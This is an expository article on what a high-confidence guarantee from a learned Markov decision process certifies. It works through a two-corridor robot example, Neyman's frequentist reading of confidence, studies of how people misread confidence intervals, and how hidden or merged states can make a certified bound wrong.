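# What a high-confidence guarantee on a learned world model certifies, and what it leaves open

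## How a world model learned from data gets a confidence guarantee

A world model describes mathematically how an environment responds to the actions of a system in it, such as a delivery robot or an autopilot. For each situation and action, it gives the probabilities of what happens next. Engineers use such models to calculate how likely a system is to fail. The calculation covers every course of events the model allows, including those that never came up in testing. Computer scientists call this verification, or model checking.

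Textbook verification starts from exact probabilities, which people rarely have in practice. Nobody can look up the chance that a particular robot slips on a particular floor, for example. Over roughly the last two decades, researchers have worked out how to estimate the probabilities from data and carry the uncertainty of the estimates through to the final answer. The result is typically a statement like "with probability at least 99%, the true dynamics lie in this set", followed by an upper bound on the failure probability that holds for every member of the set. The statement is a theorem whose proof rests on premises, and anyone who issues the guarantee or relies on it needs to know them.

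### The Markov decision process

Most of this work describes the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and a function P that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state s and action a. The probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, written P(s, a, s′), is called a transition probability. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Together, the MDP and the policy determine the probability of any event of interest, such as reaching a goal, and that probability is the policy's value.

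"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still affects what happens next.

A small case, the two-corridor example, can carry the whole method. A robot has to cross two corridors, one after the other, and it may slip in each. It recovers from a single slip and fails if it slips in both. It has only one action, to go on, so there is no policy to choose. Five states suffice:

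- at the first corridor
- at the second corridor, no slip so far
- at the second corridor, after a slip
- arrived
- failed

The model needs two states for the second corridor because a slip there ends the crossing if the robot also slipped in the first corridor, but does no lasting harm if it did not. If the robot slips with probability p₁ in the first corridor and p₂ in the second, it fails with probability p₁ × p₂. Using the same p₂ whether or not the robot has just slipped is a modelling decision.

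In real applications, engineers have to construct the states, because quantities such as a drone's position and speed vary continuously. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to divide the continuous space into finitely many regions and treat each region as one state. The paper's drone models have between 787 and 2,430 states and up to 14.9 million transitions. This construction also requires some assumption about the physics, for example that the engineers know the equations of motion and lack only the distribution of a random disturbance.

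### From counts to an interval

The data are a record of transitions, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. Engineers collect them by letting the system run, or by putting a simulator into a chosen state and sampling the next state. They then count how often the system took action a in state s, and how often doing so led to state s′. The second count divided by the first estimates the transition probability P(s, a, s′).

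Suppose the robot makes 100,000 test crossings and slips 2,090 times in each of the two corridors, a slip rate of 2.09% in each. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated failure probability of about 0.00044, or 44 failed crossings in 100,000. This is a sensible best guess, but it carries no guarantee, because the true slip rates could well be somewhat higher than the test rates.

A confidence interval supplies the missing margin. The simplest one comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a result about averages of independent, bounded random quantities. For a single transition probability with n samples, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, give the half-width as

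c = √( ln(2/γ) / (2n) ),

where γ is the error probability that the analyst allows for this one interval. The interval runs from the estimated rate minus c to the estimated rate plus c, cut off at 0 and 1. Whatever the true rate may be, the procedure produces an interval that misses it with probability at most γ.

With little data, the inequality rules out very little. Meggendorfer and colleagues give the example of a die thrown five times without showing a particular face. At γ = 0.1, the inequality confines the probability of that face to the range from 0 to 0.55. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The error probability γ enters only through a logarithm, so making it much smaller requires comparatively few extra samples.

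### Dividing the error allowance

A model with many transitions has many intervals, and each has its own chance of missing the true transition probability. The guarantee covers all the intervals together, so analysts fix a total error allowance δ, for a confidence level of 1−δ, and divide δ among them. In the basic construction that Schnitzer and colleagues review, every combination of state, action and next state gets an equal share, γ = δ/|S×A×S|, where |S×A×S| is the number of such combinations.

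The division works because of the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. If k intervals each miss with probability at most δ/k, the chance that any of them misses is at most δ. This holds even if the misses tend to occur together, so the intervals need not be independent of one another, though the samples used for each interval must be. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that if the intervals are independent, each may use an error probability of 1−(1−δ)^(1/k) instead of δ/k. With δ = 0.01 and two intervals, the gain is negligible, from 0.005 to 0.00501.

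Known structure can reduce the number of shares much further. Where a state and action have only two possible outcomes, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so a corridor needs an interval only for "slip". Where the model assigns the same unknown probability to two transitions, the analyst can pool their counts and compute one interval for both, which Schnitzer and colleagues call parameter tying. The two-corridor example then has two unknown rates, p₁ and p₂, with 100,000 samples each.

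Now the numbers. Take δ = 0.01, a confidence level of 99%. Each rate gets γ = 0.005, and the half-width is

c = √( ln(400) / 200,000 ) ≈ 0.0055.

Each slip rate therefore lies between about 0.0154 and 0.0264, with at most a 1% chance that one or both of these statements are wrong.

The narrow interval depends on pooling the test crossings, a modelling decision that assumes a slip in the first corridor doesn't change the slip rate in the second. Only 2,090 of the test crossings reached the second corridor after a slip. If the model had kept a separate slip rate for them, Hoeffding's formula (with δ now split three ways) would give that rate a half-width of about 0.039, seven times wider.

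*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) names dividing the allowance among all the intervals as a practical limitation in large models, since a strict requirement on every interval calls for many samples. The largest aircraft benchmark in *Robust Parameter Learning* has 4,285,228 transitions. By Hoeffding's formula, dividing an allowance of δ = 0.001 among all of them roughly triples the number of samples needed for an interval of a given width, compared with giving the whole allowance to a single interval. That increase is substantial but hardly prohibitive. The greater difficulty is probably that every state and action needs its own samples, and an ordinary run of the system may hardly ever visit some states. For a state and action without any data, the interval is 0 to 1.

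### The uncertainty set and the worst case

Together, the intervals define the uncertainty set, which contains every choice of transition probabilities that falls within the intervals and adds up to one in each state. An MDP whose transition probabilities are given as intervals instead of single numbers is called an interval MDP. In the two-corridor example, the uncertainty set is a small square containing every pair (p₁, p₂) with both rates between 0.0154 and 0.0264.

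The set covers only the transitions that the modeller listed as possible. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) assumes, as most authors do, that each state's possible successors are known and only their probabilities are unknown. If the successors are unknown, the paper notes, the analyst needs at least a lower bound on the non-zero probabilities, because finitely many samples can never rule out an unseen transition of arbitrarily small probability.

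Verification over the set is called robust. The verifier, the program that does the calculation, looks for the member of the set under which the system performs worst and reports the performance there. The literature often describes this as a game: the policy picks an action, and then an opponent, by convention "nature", picks the least favourable probabilities that the intervals permit. For a probability of reaching a goal, the robust value of each state satisfies

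V(s) = maxₐ min_μ Σ μ(s′) · V(s′),

where μ ranges over the permitted distributions for s and a, the sum runs over next states s′, and goal states have value 1. In a model with loops the program applies this equation over and over until the values settle, a procedure known as robust value iteration.

For the robot one pass is enough, working backwards from the end and asking for the highest probability of failure:

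1. At the second corridor after a slip, the robot fails with probability p₂. The highest permitted value is 0.0264.
2. At the second corridor without a slip, the robot can no longer fail, so the probability is 0.
3. At the first corridor, the probability is p₁ × 0.0264 + (1−p₁) × 0. It is highest when p₁ is also 0.0264, which gives 0.0264 × 0.0264 ≈ 0.0007.

The certified bound is therefore about 0.0007, or 70 failures in 100,000 crossings. This is roughly 60% higher than the best guess of 44 because the bound has to hold with high confidence.

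Some of this looseness is avoidable, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to any bounded quantity and does not use the fact that slips are rare. Meggendorfer and colleagues found in their comparison that the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is built for counts of successes and failures, is narrower for rates near 0 or 1. On the same data and with the same δ, it puts each slip rate at no more than about 0.0222, and the certified bound falls to about 0.0005. The two-corridor example still uses the Hoeffding figure of 0.0007 as its base number because a reader can check it with a pocket calculator and the choice of interval changes none of the premises.

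### The theorem and its proof

The standard theorem has two halves. In the form that Schnitzer and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper, the first half is that the true transition probabilities lie in the uncertainty set with probability at least 1−δ. This event is called coverage. The second half is a consequence: for any policy π and any state s,

Pr[ V_U(π, s) ≤ V_M(π, s) ] ≥ 1−δ.

Here V_M is the policy's value in the true MDP, and V_U is its robust value, the lowest value over the uncertainty set. The value measures something desirable, such as the probability of a safe crossing. For a failure probability, the inequality reverses, so the true probability is at most the certified bound. The percentage describes how often the procedure would give a valid bound if the data collection were repeated many times.

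The first half follows from dividing δ among the intervals. Coverage fails only if at least one interval misses its target, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most δ.

The second half of the argument needs no statistics. Suppose coverage holds and the true slip rates are 0.021 and 0.024, which makes the true failure probability about 0.0005. Both rates lie inside their intervals, so this pair is among those the verifier searched for the worst case. The certified bound is the maximum failure probability over all those pairs, so it is at least 0.0005. The same reasoning applies to every set and every policy, so the bound holds whenever coverage holds. The probability that the bound holds is therefore at least the probability of coverage, which is at least 1−δ.

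The theorem guarantees the bound only when coverage holds. If coverage fails, the bound may still be correct by chance. With true rates of 0.030 and 0.020, the first rate lies outside its interval, so coverage has failed, but the failure probability is 0.0006 and the bound of 0.0007 is still correct. If the rate were 0.030 in both corridors, the failure probability would be 0.0009 and the bound would be wrong.

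Coverage does not depend on the policy, so if the uncertainty set contains the true model, the robust values of all policies are valid at the same time. An engineer can therefore compute the set first, search for the policy with the best worst case over it, and report that policy's robust value at the original confidence level, with no correction for the search.

A valid guarantee can still be too loose to be useful. Schnitzer and colleagues tested several constructions on a simulated Mars rover with 191,868 states, using 100,000 sampled runs and a confidence level of 99.9%. The ordinary intervals, even with pooled counts, placed the mission's probability of success between 0 and 0.797. The lower bound of 0 is correct but useless, because every probability is at least 0. When the researchers also used the known formulas that tie the rover's transition probabilities to six shared parameters,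 the same data gave a range from 0.488 to 0.515. The narrower range came from adding an assumption about the structure of the world. The smaller two-corridor example also relies on such an assumption. Its bound is tight because the model has only five states and two unknown rates, and the data did not establish that these are enough.

### The premises

All the contact with reality is in the first half of the theorem, and there the proof takes four things as given:

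1. **Correct states.** The states, the possible moves between them and any probabilities that the model treats as equal match the real system, so that the current state and action settle the chances of what comes next.
2. **Samples gathered as assumed.** The recorded transitions from each state and action are independent draws from the one distribution that the analyst wants to estimate.
3. **An analysis fixed in advance.** The analyst settled the model, the number of samples, the type of interval and the division of δ before looking at the data, and spent δ only once, a condition that Kueffner and colleagues find most earlier work in this field to violate.
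4. **Unchanged dynamics.** The transition probabilities during use are the same as they were while the engineers collected the data.

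## What the confidence level refers to

Suppose that all four premises hold for the robot. Its engineers have an uncertainty set in which both slip rates lie between 0.0154 and 0.0264, and they attach the figure 99% to it. A reader of their certificate could take that figure in at least three ways:

- If the engineers repeated the data collection many times, at least 99% of the sets they computed would contain the true slip rates.
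- This particular set, from 0.0154 to 0.0264, contains the true slip rates with probability 99%.
- The model of the robot is 99% likely to be correct.

The proof establishes only the statement about repetitions. A probability for this particular set requires an additional input, which the engineers have not supplied. The proof gives even less support for a probability that the model is correct, because it assumes the five states and the two fixed slip rates.

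### Neyman's long run

Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, set out this distinction in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation Based on the Classical Theory of Probability* (1937).

Neyman first considered the obvious alternative, Bayes' theorem. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown quantity before the data come in, and updates that distribution using the data. Neyman thought statisticians could use this only in exceptional cases. He argued that the unknown quantity is generally a constant, so it has no probability distribution, and that where it does vary at random, people usually don't know its distribution. The slip rate of one particular corridor floor is a constant in this sense.

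Neyman therefore moved the probability from the unknown quantity to the ends of the interval. Write θ for the unknown constant and E for the sample. Before anyone has drawn the sample, the lower limit L(E) and the upper limit U(E) are random, because they depend on E. Neyman required that

P( L(E) ≤ θ ≤ U(E) | θ ) = α

for every value that θ might have, with α a number close to one, such as 0.99. (This α is the confidence level 1−δ.) The modern definition asks only for a probability of at least α, as Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, note. The robot's intervals make heavy use of that latitude. For a slip rate near 2% and 100,000 crossings, the half-width of 0.0055 is about twelve times the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimated rate and the true one. Repeated data collections would produce a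 miss far less often than once in a hundred.

The statistician then draws the sample, computes the two limits, and states that θ lies between them. Someone who always follows this routine, Neyman wrote, will be correct "in about 99 per cent. of all cases". The proportion of correct statements will approach 99% even if the statistician deals with a thousand different problems, each with its own unknown quantity and its own kind of data. For a firm that certifies robots one week and drones the next, the 99% refers to the proportion of correct certificates in the whole series.

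Suppose a finished calculation gives limits of 1 and 2. Neyman's answer to whether the probability that θ lies between them equals α was "obviously in the negative", because θ, 1 and 2 are all constants. The probability is therefore either one or zero, and the statistician doesn't know which. He compared the statistician to the owner of a roulette table, who knows roughly how often the bank wins over a long series of games, but can't guess how the gamblers have bet from learning that the ball has stopped at number 1.

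Neyman addressed his advice to a statistician who "is certain" of the form of the probability law behind the data, and a footnote restricts his claim about long-run repetitions to observations that follow the assumed law. Later users have tended to drop this condition.

### When the data give an interval away

Even if 99% of the sets contain the truth, something in the data sometimes distinguishes a particular set from the rest, so 99% may not be the right probability for that set. When nothing distinguishes it, a practical reader may find Neyman's refusal to assign it 99% too strict.

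Morey and colleagues adapt an old example from the statistical literature. A submersible 10 metres long has lost contact with its support ship, and rescuers need to find its hatch, which is exactly halfway along the hull. They see where two bubbles surface, each released from a random point along the hull, and estimate that the hatch lies between them. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so half the time the two come from opposite sides and the stretch between them contains the hatch. This stretch is therefore a valid 50% confidence interval.

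Suppose the bubbles surface at 0.5 and 9.5 metres along some line. No bubble can come from more than 5 metres away from the hatch, so the hatch must be between 4.5 and 5.5 metres, and the "50%" interval between the bubbles is certain to contain it. If the bubbles surface at 1 and 1.5 metres instead, the hatch could be anywhere between −3.5 and 6 metres, and the interval covers only half a metre of that range. Among all pairs of bubbles half a metre apart, only about 5% have the hatch between them. The procedure is right half the time overall, but a rescuer who has seen the bubbles should not give the interval a 50% chance of containing the hatch in either case.

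The paper also gives a cruder example, which uses two independent measurements of some quantity. The interval contains all numbers if the first measurement is larger than the second, and is empty otherwise. Half of these intervals contain the true value, so this too is a valid 50% procedure, but anyone who sees the interval can tell whether it contains the true value.

Software for social scientists computes a confidence interval with a similar defect. The interval estimates ω², the share of variation in a measurement that differences between groups account for. With three groups of ten participants and a test statistic of 0.175, the 68% interval runs from 0 to about 0.01. If the statistic falls to 0.174, the interval is empty. ω² must have some value, so an empty 68% interval certainly misses it.

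The robot's 100,000 crossings produce nothing so strange, but they do illustrate another argument in the paper, about nested intervals. The Clopper–Pearson set, which stops at a slip rate of 0.0222, lies inside the Hoeffding set, which reaches 0.0264, and both come from procedures with 99% confidence. If each set had a 99% probability of containing the truth, the region between them, which includes a slip rate of 0.024, would have probability zero merely because the two formulas differ. The contradiction disappears if 99% instead describes how often each procedure produces a set containing the truth when that procedure is repeated.

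### How researchers read intervals

Confusion between the procedure and the particular interval seems to be common, even among people who use confidence intervals for a living. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave a paper questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students who had not yet studied statistical inference, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at three Dutch universities. The questionnaire described a professor who reports a 95% confidence interval for a mean, from 0.1 to 0.4. Respondents had to mark six statements as true or false, and the instructions warned that all, several or none might be correct. The researchers who designed the study regarded all six as false. After excluding two incomplete or contradictory answer sheets, they found the following shares of respondents who marked each statement as true:

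| Statement, in shortened form | First-year students | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean is above 0 with probability at least 95% | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The mean equals 0 with probability below 5% | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that the mean equals 0 is likely to be wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| The mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4 with probability 95% | 58% | 50% | 59% |
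| We can be 95% confident that the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| In 95% of repetitions, the mean falls between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66% | 79% | 58% |

The final statement is close to the correct reading, but it treats the true mean as changing from one repetition to the next, when the mean is fixed and the limits of the interval change. On average, first-year students accepted 3.51 of the six statements, master's students 3.24 and researchers 3.45. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six, and respondents who rated their own statistical experience more highly did no better.

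The psychologists Miller and Ulrich soon challenged these results, arguing that several of the statements are acceptable under ordinary meanings of "probability". On their reading, being 95% confident in a statement means treating it as a random pick from a collection in which 95% of the statements are true, with no other information to go on. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that there usually is other information, because any one interval belongs to many collections with different success rates. Their example is the standard 95% interval for a mean, computed from ten participants. When the spread in the sample happens to be 1.4 times the true spread, 99.8% of these intervals contain the true mean. Even without knowing the true spread, a statistician can show that wider intervals contain the true mean more than 95% of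 the time and narrower ones less than 95% of the time.

The reply also reanalyzed the questionnaire responses. Someone who read the questionnaire as Miller and Ulrich proposed should accept the first five statements and reject the sixth. Only 7 of 151 respondents did so (the reply calls the 151 "non-students", though they apparently include the master's students). Of those who agreed that the mean had a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, only 51% agreed that it had at least a 95% probability of being above 0, although the second statement follows from the first under any meaning of "probability".

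García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016) made a different criticism in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*. The questionnaire had no statement that its designers thought correct and no "I don't know" option, so every guess of "true" counted as a misconception. The critics repeated the study in Madrid with 313 first-year and 158 master's students, adding two statements they considered correct. First-year students accepted the supposedly correct and incorrect statements at about the same rate, as people who are guessing would. Master's students tended to accept the added statements more often. The critics later asked 144 of the master's students which items they would rather have left blank, and only 15 said all their answers had been informed.

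One of the added statements assigned a probability of 0.95 to the professor's claim about where the mean lies. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, count this as a distinct mistake because it assigns a probability to a fixed quantity after the interval is known. Their review covers 55 studies of how people read statistical results, about a dozen of them on confidence intervals, with more than 5,700 participants. People across professions and countries had difficulties, and more senior people did not consistently do better.

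The critics are probably right that the Dutch percentages do not measure firm misconceptions. Tossing a coin for each answer would lead to three accepted statements on average, which is close to the researchers' result. But for someone who issues a guarantee, readers who don't know what it means are as much of a problem as readers who are definitely mistaken. Many people who see a bare "99%" on a certificate will not be able to tell whether it describes the procedure or the set in front of them.

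### What a credible set adds and costs

Most people who ask for a guarantee probably want the probability that their particular set contains the unknown quantity. When Neyman first presented his theory in 1934, the statistician Bowley complained that it didn't provide this, saying he was "not at all sure that the 'confidence' is not a 'confidence trick'". As Morey and colleagues recount, Bowley thought the method showed only that either the unknown quantity was within the limits or something improbable had happened. Weighing these two possibilities requires a prior, which Neyman had wanted to avoid.

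Bayesian statisticians accept a prior so that they can state the probability that a particular set contains the unknown quantity. They multiply the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the quantity, and rescale the product so that it adds up to one. This gives the posterior distribution. A 99% credible set is any set that holds 99% of the posterior probability. In the submersible example, if the prior treats all positions of the hatch alike, the middle half of the positions that the bubbles still allow is a 50% credible interval. It is wide when the bubbles are close together and narrow when they are far apart, but its probability of containing the hatch is always 50%.

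For the robot, a simple prior treats all slip rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, independently for each corridor. After 2,090 slips in 100,000 crossings, a 99% credible set puts each rate between about 0.0197 and 0.0222. The worst-case failure probability over that set is about 0.0005, practically the same as the Clopper–Pearson method gives. With this much data and such a flat prior, Bayesians and frequentists get nearly the same numbers, though they interpret the 99% differently.

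A credible set can be misleading when the prior is wrong. Suppose an engineer trusts the floor manufacturer and adopts a prior that rules out slip rates above 1.5%. No amount of data can move the posterior beyond that limit, because a prior probability of zero stays at zero after every update. After the same 100,000 crossings, the posterior concentrates just under 1.5%, and the worst case over the credible set is about 0.0002, roughly half the best guess of 0.00044. The engineer can correctly report a 99% posterior probability for a set that almost certainly excludes the true slip rate. A confidence interval avoids this failure because its coverage must hold for every possible slip rate.

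For the same reason, an ordinary credible set does not give the probability that the model is correct. The robot's prior covers only pairs of slip rates within the five-state model. It assigns zero probability to worlds where a slip in the first corridor makes a slip in the second more likely, so the posterior does too. Engineers could put a prior over several rival models and compute a posterior probability for each, but those probabilities would still add up to one even if the true model were not among them.

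### The risk of deploying and failing

Morey and colleagues report that Neyman wrote in 1941 that the statistician decides to behave as if the true value were inside the computed interval. This decision involves no belief about the interval. For a safety guarantee, it raises a practical question about how much risk someone runs by always behaving that way.

The guarantee involves two numbers. The certified bound, p, limits how often the robot fails if coverage holds, for instance through slips on a floor. The error allowance, δ, limits how often data collection yields unlucky samples that produce a set without coverage.

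Suppose the engineers decide in advance to deploy the robot only if the certified bound comes out at or below p. They collect the data, compute the bound and, if it is low enough, send the robot on one crossing. Deployment followed by failure can come about in two ways:

1. Coverage holds, and the robot fails anyway. Its true failure probability is then no greater than the certified bound, which is at most p, since otherwise the engineers would not have deployed it. This contributes at most p.
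2. Coverage does not hold. That has probability at most δ. Even if the robot then fails for certain, this contributes at most δ.

Adding the two gives

P(deploy and fail) ≤ p + δ.

With p = 0.0007 and δ = 0.01, the total is 0.0107, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from δ. A reader who sees only "failure probability at most 0.0007" would underestimate the bound on the whole plan's risk by a factor of about fifteen.

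For the robot, the sum of p and δ is a slightly looser bound than necessary. If the robot's true failure probability is at most p, the risk is at most p. If it is above p, the robot could have been deployed only because coverage failed, so the risk is at most δ. The risk is therefore at most the larger of p and δ. The sum is the safe general rule because engineers often use the data to choose a policy as well, and the true failure probability then varies from one data set to the next.

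Over 100 crossings, the probability of deploying the robot and seeing at least one failure is at most 100p + δ, which is 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.08. The bound p is added once for each crossing, but δ is added only once, because all the crossings rely on the same data. For the same reason, a failure of coverage would affect every robot in a fleet that shares the certificate.

The inequality requires no prior because it describes the plan before the data are collected. It bounds the probability that a system is both deployed and fails. If engineers deploy only when the certificate is favorable, the failure rate among deployed systems can exceed this bound.

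### The price of a smaller δ

If δ makes up most of the total, the natural response is to shrink it, and this costs remarkably little. Because δ enters Hoeffding's formula only through a logarithm, making it ten times smaller adds about 2.3 to that logarithm, however small δ already is. For a δ of one in a billion, each of the robot's two intervals gets half of that, and the half-width becomes

c = √( ln(4,000,000,000) / 200,000 ) ≈ 0.0105.

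The highest permitted slip rate rises to 0.0314, and its square, the certified bound, to about 0.001. The same calculation for other values of δ gives:

| δ | Half-width | Highest slip rate | Certified bound p | p + δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0055 | 0.0264 | 0.00070 | 0.0107 |
| 0.001 | 0.0064 | 0.0273 | 0.00075 | 0.00175 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0080 | 0.0289 | 0.00084 | 0.00085 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.0105 | 0.0314 | 0.00099 | 0.00099 |

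Cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a hundred thousand makes the total about twelve times smaller. The total is lowest at a δ of roughly 0.00002. Below that, the wider intervals add more to the total than the smaller δ removes. The customary 99% is an odd choice for a safety case, because the engineers could have had a much lower total from the same data.

They could also keep the certified bound at 0.0007 by collecting more data. Holding the half-width at 0.0055 with a δ of one in a billion takes about 3.7 times as many test crossings, or 370,000. If they used Clopper–Pearson intervals instead of Hoeffding's inequality, the same change in δ would still raise the certified bound only slightly, from about 0.0005 to about 0.0006.

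The confidence level is thus a setting that the analyst chooses before the calculation. An auditor who reads "99.9999999% confidence" on the robot's certificate learns that someone chose a small δ and accepted a bound about 40% higher in exchange. That is weak evidence that the model deserves trust, because the calculation still relies on the same 100,000 crossings, five states and premises. If someone waxed both floors after the tests and the slip rates rose to 4%, the robot would fail in 0.0016 of its crossings, more than any certified bound in the table. If the auditor puts the chance that some such premise is false at one in a hundred, that chance is ten million times larger than the δ on the certificate.

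## Checking the state space: hidden state and merged states

The robot's certificate can be wrong even if nobody alters the floors after the tests. Suppose cleaners mop at irregular hours, so that both corridors are wet in 10% of crossings. The robot slips with probability 0.2 in each wet corridor and 0.001 in each dry one. Whether the floors are wet or dry, a slip in the first corridor doesn't itself change the chance of a slip in the second. The engineers don't record wetness, and their five states leave it out. Wetness is a hidden state, meaning a feature of the world that affects what happens next but is missing from the model's states.

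The average slip rate in each corridor is the same as before:

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0209.

The engineers therefore still count about 2,090 slips per corridor, and they compute the same intervals, from 0.0154 to 0.0264, and the same certified bound of 0.0007. But the probability of slipping in both corridors is now

0.1 × 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0040.

The robot fails in about 400 of 100,000 crossings, when its certificate allows for at most 70.

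Both intervals are correct. In each corridor taken alone, slips in different crossings are independent, as Hoeffding's inequality requires, and have probability 0.0209, which both intervals contain. The verifier's mistake is to multiply the two rates, which is correct only if a slip in the first corridor doesn't change the probability of a slip in the second. About 96% of the crossings with a slip in the first corridor take place on a wet floor, so a slip there raises the probability of a slip in the second from 0.0209 to 0.19.

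More data widens the gap between the certified bound and the true failure probability. After 10 million test crossings, the half-width shrinks to about 0.00055 and the bound to 0.00046, so the true failure probability is almost nine times the bound, up from about six times. A stricter confidence level doesn't help either, because with the original 100,000 crossings the bound would reach the true value of 0.0040 only at a δ of about 10⁻¹⁵⁵.

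### Why no pair of slip rates is the truth

According to the certificate, the true dynamics lie in the uncertainty set, which consists of pairs of slip rates. The pair (0.0209, 0.0209) has the right rate for each corridor but makes the probability of a double slip nine times too low. The pair (0.063, 0.063) gives the right probability of a double slip but makes the slip rate in each corridor three times too high. No pair inside or outside the set gets both right, so this model has no true transition probabilities for the set to contain.

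The evidence is in the engineers' log, which records about 400 crossings with two slips. They lost it by counting the corridors separately and pooling all crossings of the second one. Statistical tests of the Markov property look for patterns of this kind. Suppose they undo the pooling and estimate a separate slip rate for the second corridor after a slip in the first. About 400 of the 2,090 crossings that reached that state ended in a second slip, so the estimate is 0.19, give or take 0.039. With δ split three ways, the certified bound becomes 0.0266 × 0.2305 ≈ 0.0061, which is true but nearly nine times the old bound.

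The repair adds memory to the state, so that the slip rate in the second corridor depends on what happened in the first. This memory covers the robot's entire history when there are two corridors, but it wouldn't if there were a third. If a robot slips in the first corridor but not the second, the floor is still wet with probability 95%, so the robot slips in the third with probability 0.19. A model whose state records only the preceding corridor gives a probability of 0.017, eleven times too low.

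The same thing happens when engineers divide a continuous space into regions, even if the original description left nothing out. *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a point that moves around a circle by between 90 and 108 degrees at every step. The probabilities for the next angle depend only on the current angle, so the motion is Markov. The point can move from region 2 to region 1, but never if it was in region 1 just before region 2. When only the region is recorded, the next region therefore depends on the last two, and a model with one state per region cannot represent that.

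Banse and colleagues use sequences of the last ℓ regions as states. With n regions, this gives up to n^ℓ states and n times as many possible transitions. Their experiment has 25 regions, so a memory of three steps gives up to 15,625 states and 390,625 transitions, which they estimated from one run of 100,000 observations. Longer memory brought the model closer to the true distribution at most time steps. However, their error bounds assume an unlimited record of a system that settles into a single long-run distribution, so the bounds cover the error from merging states but not the error from limited data. A confidence guarantee would also require estimating every one of those transitions from its own samples.

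### What the counts estimate when states are merged

Wetness was hidden because nobody recorded it. Often the engineers do have the detailed state and merge many detailed states into one to keep the model small, which is called state abstraction. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it out for reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error. If s̄ is a merged state, the counts for action a estimate

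T̄(s̄′ | s̄, a) = Σ ω(s, a) · Pr(s̄′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over the detailed states s inside s̄, and ω(s, a) is the share of the samples that started from s. For the robot, the weights are 0.1 for wet floors and 0.9 for dry ones. The slip rates of 0.2 and 0.001 are facts about floors and wheels. The weights are facts about the tests, and they change when someone gathers the data differently.

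Suppose the test operators can see the floor and cancel most runs when it is wet, so that only 1% of the recorded crossings are wet. The slip rate in the log is then 0.003, and from 100,000 such crossings the engineers would certify a failure probability of at most 0.00007. Once the robot works alone, nobody cancels the wet runs, so the floor is wet in 10% of crossings again. The robot then fails with probability 0.0040, more than fifty times the certified bound, although neither the floors nor the robot changed.

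Adding memory does not solve this problem. If the engineers give the robot a separate slip rate after a slip, the certified bound from the operators' log is about 0.0021, still only half the true figure. The slip rate after a slip is also a mixture over wet and dry floors, and the same selective tests determine its weights.

With merged states, engineers also can't search the uncertainty set for the best policy without a correction, because that requires the transition probabilities to be the same under every policy. A new policy may reach the same merged state through different detailed states and so change the mixture. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states more generally that the dynamics of the merged process may depend on the time step and on the policy that gathers the data. The paper also derives conditions under which merging preserves the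 Markov property and turns them into a training objective for learning better states. A low training loss is some evidence that the states are good, but it isn't a bound that a verifier could use.

Another response is to keep the new policy close to the old one. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) prove that a program that learns a world model and its states together will steadily improve its policy if each update stays within a certain neighbourhood of the current policy. Their method matched or beat standard algorithms on a suite of 57 Atari games. The guarantee covers only improvement, so a policy that satisfies it can still fail too often.

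### Four states merged into three

Merging can also make the samples depend on one another, as a small counterexample by Starre and colleagues shows. A system has four states and only one action. States 1 and 2 are merged into A, state 3 is B and state 4 is C. The system moves as follows:

- from state 1 to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4
- from state 2 to B with probability 0.4 and to C with probability 0.6
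- from B always to state 1
- from C always to state 2

An observer sees only the letters and wants to estimate the probability of moving from A to B. The system starts in state 1, so the first departure from A leads to B with probability 0.6. If it went to B, it has come back to state 1, and the second departure leads to B with probability 0.6 again. If it went to C, it is now in state 2, and the second departure leads to B with probability 0.4. The overall probability that the second departure leads to B is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

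If the two departures were independent, both would lead to B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The actual probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The state the system returns to depends on where it went before, and merging states 1 and 2 hides this from the observer. Over a long run, the observed share of moves to B settles at 0.5, although the probability of moving to B is never 0.5 at any single departure.

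Hoeffding's inequality can cope with samples from different distributions, as the paper points out, but it does need them to be independent. Many proofs about learned models use this inequality or a relative of it, and those proofs do not carry over to data that someone gathers from a running system while seeing only merged states. (The robot's crossings escaped the problem because each one started with a fresh draw of wet or dry.)

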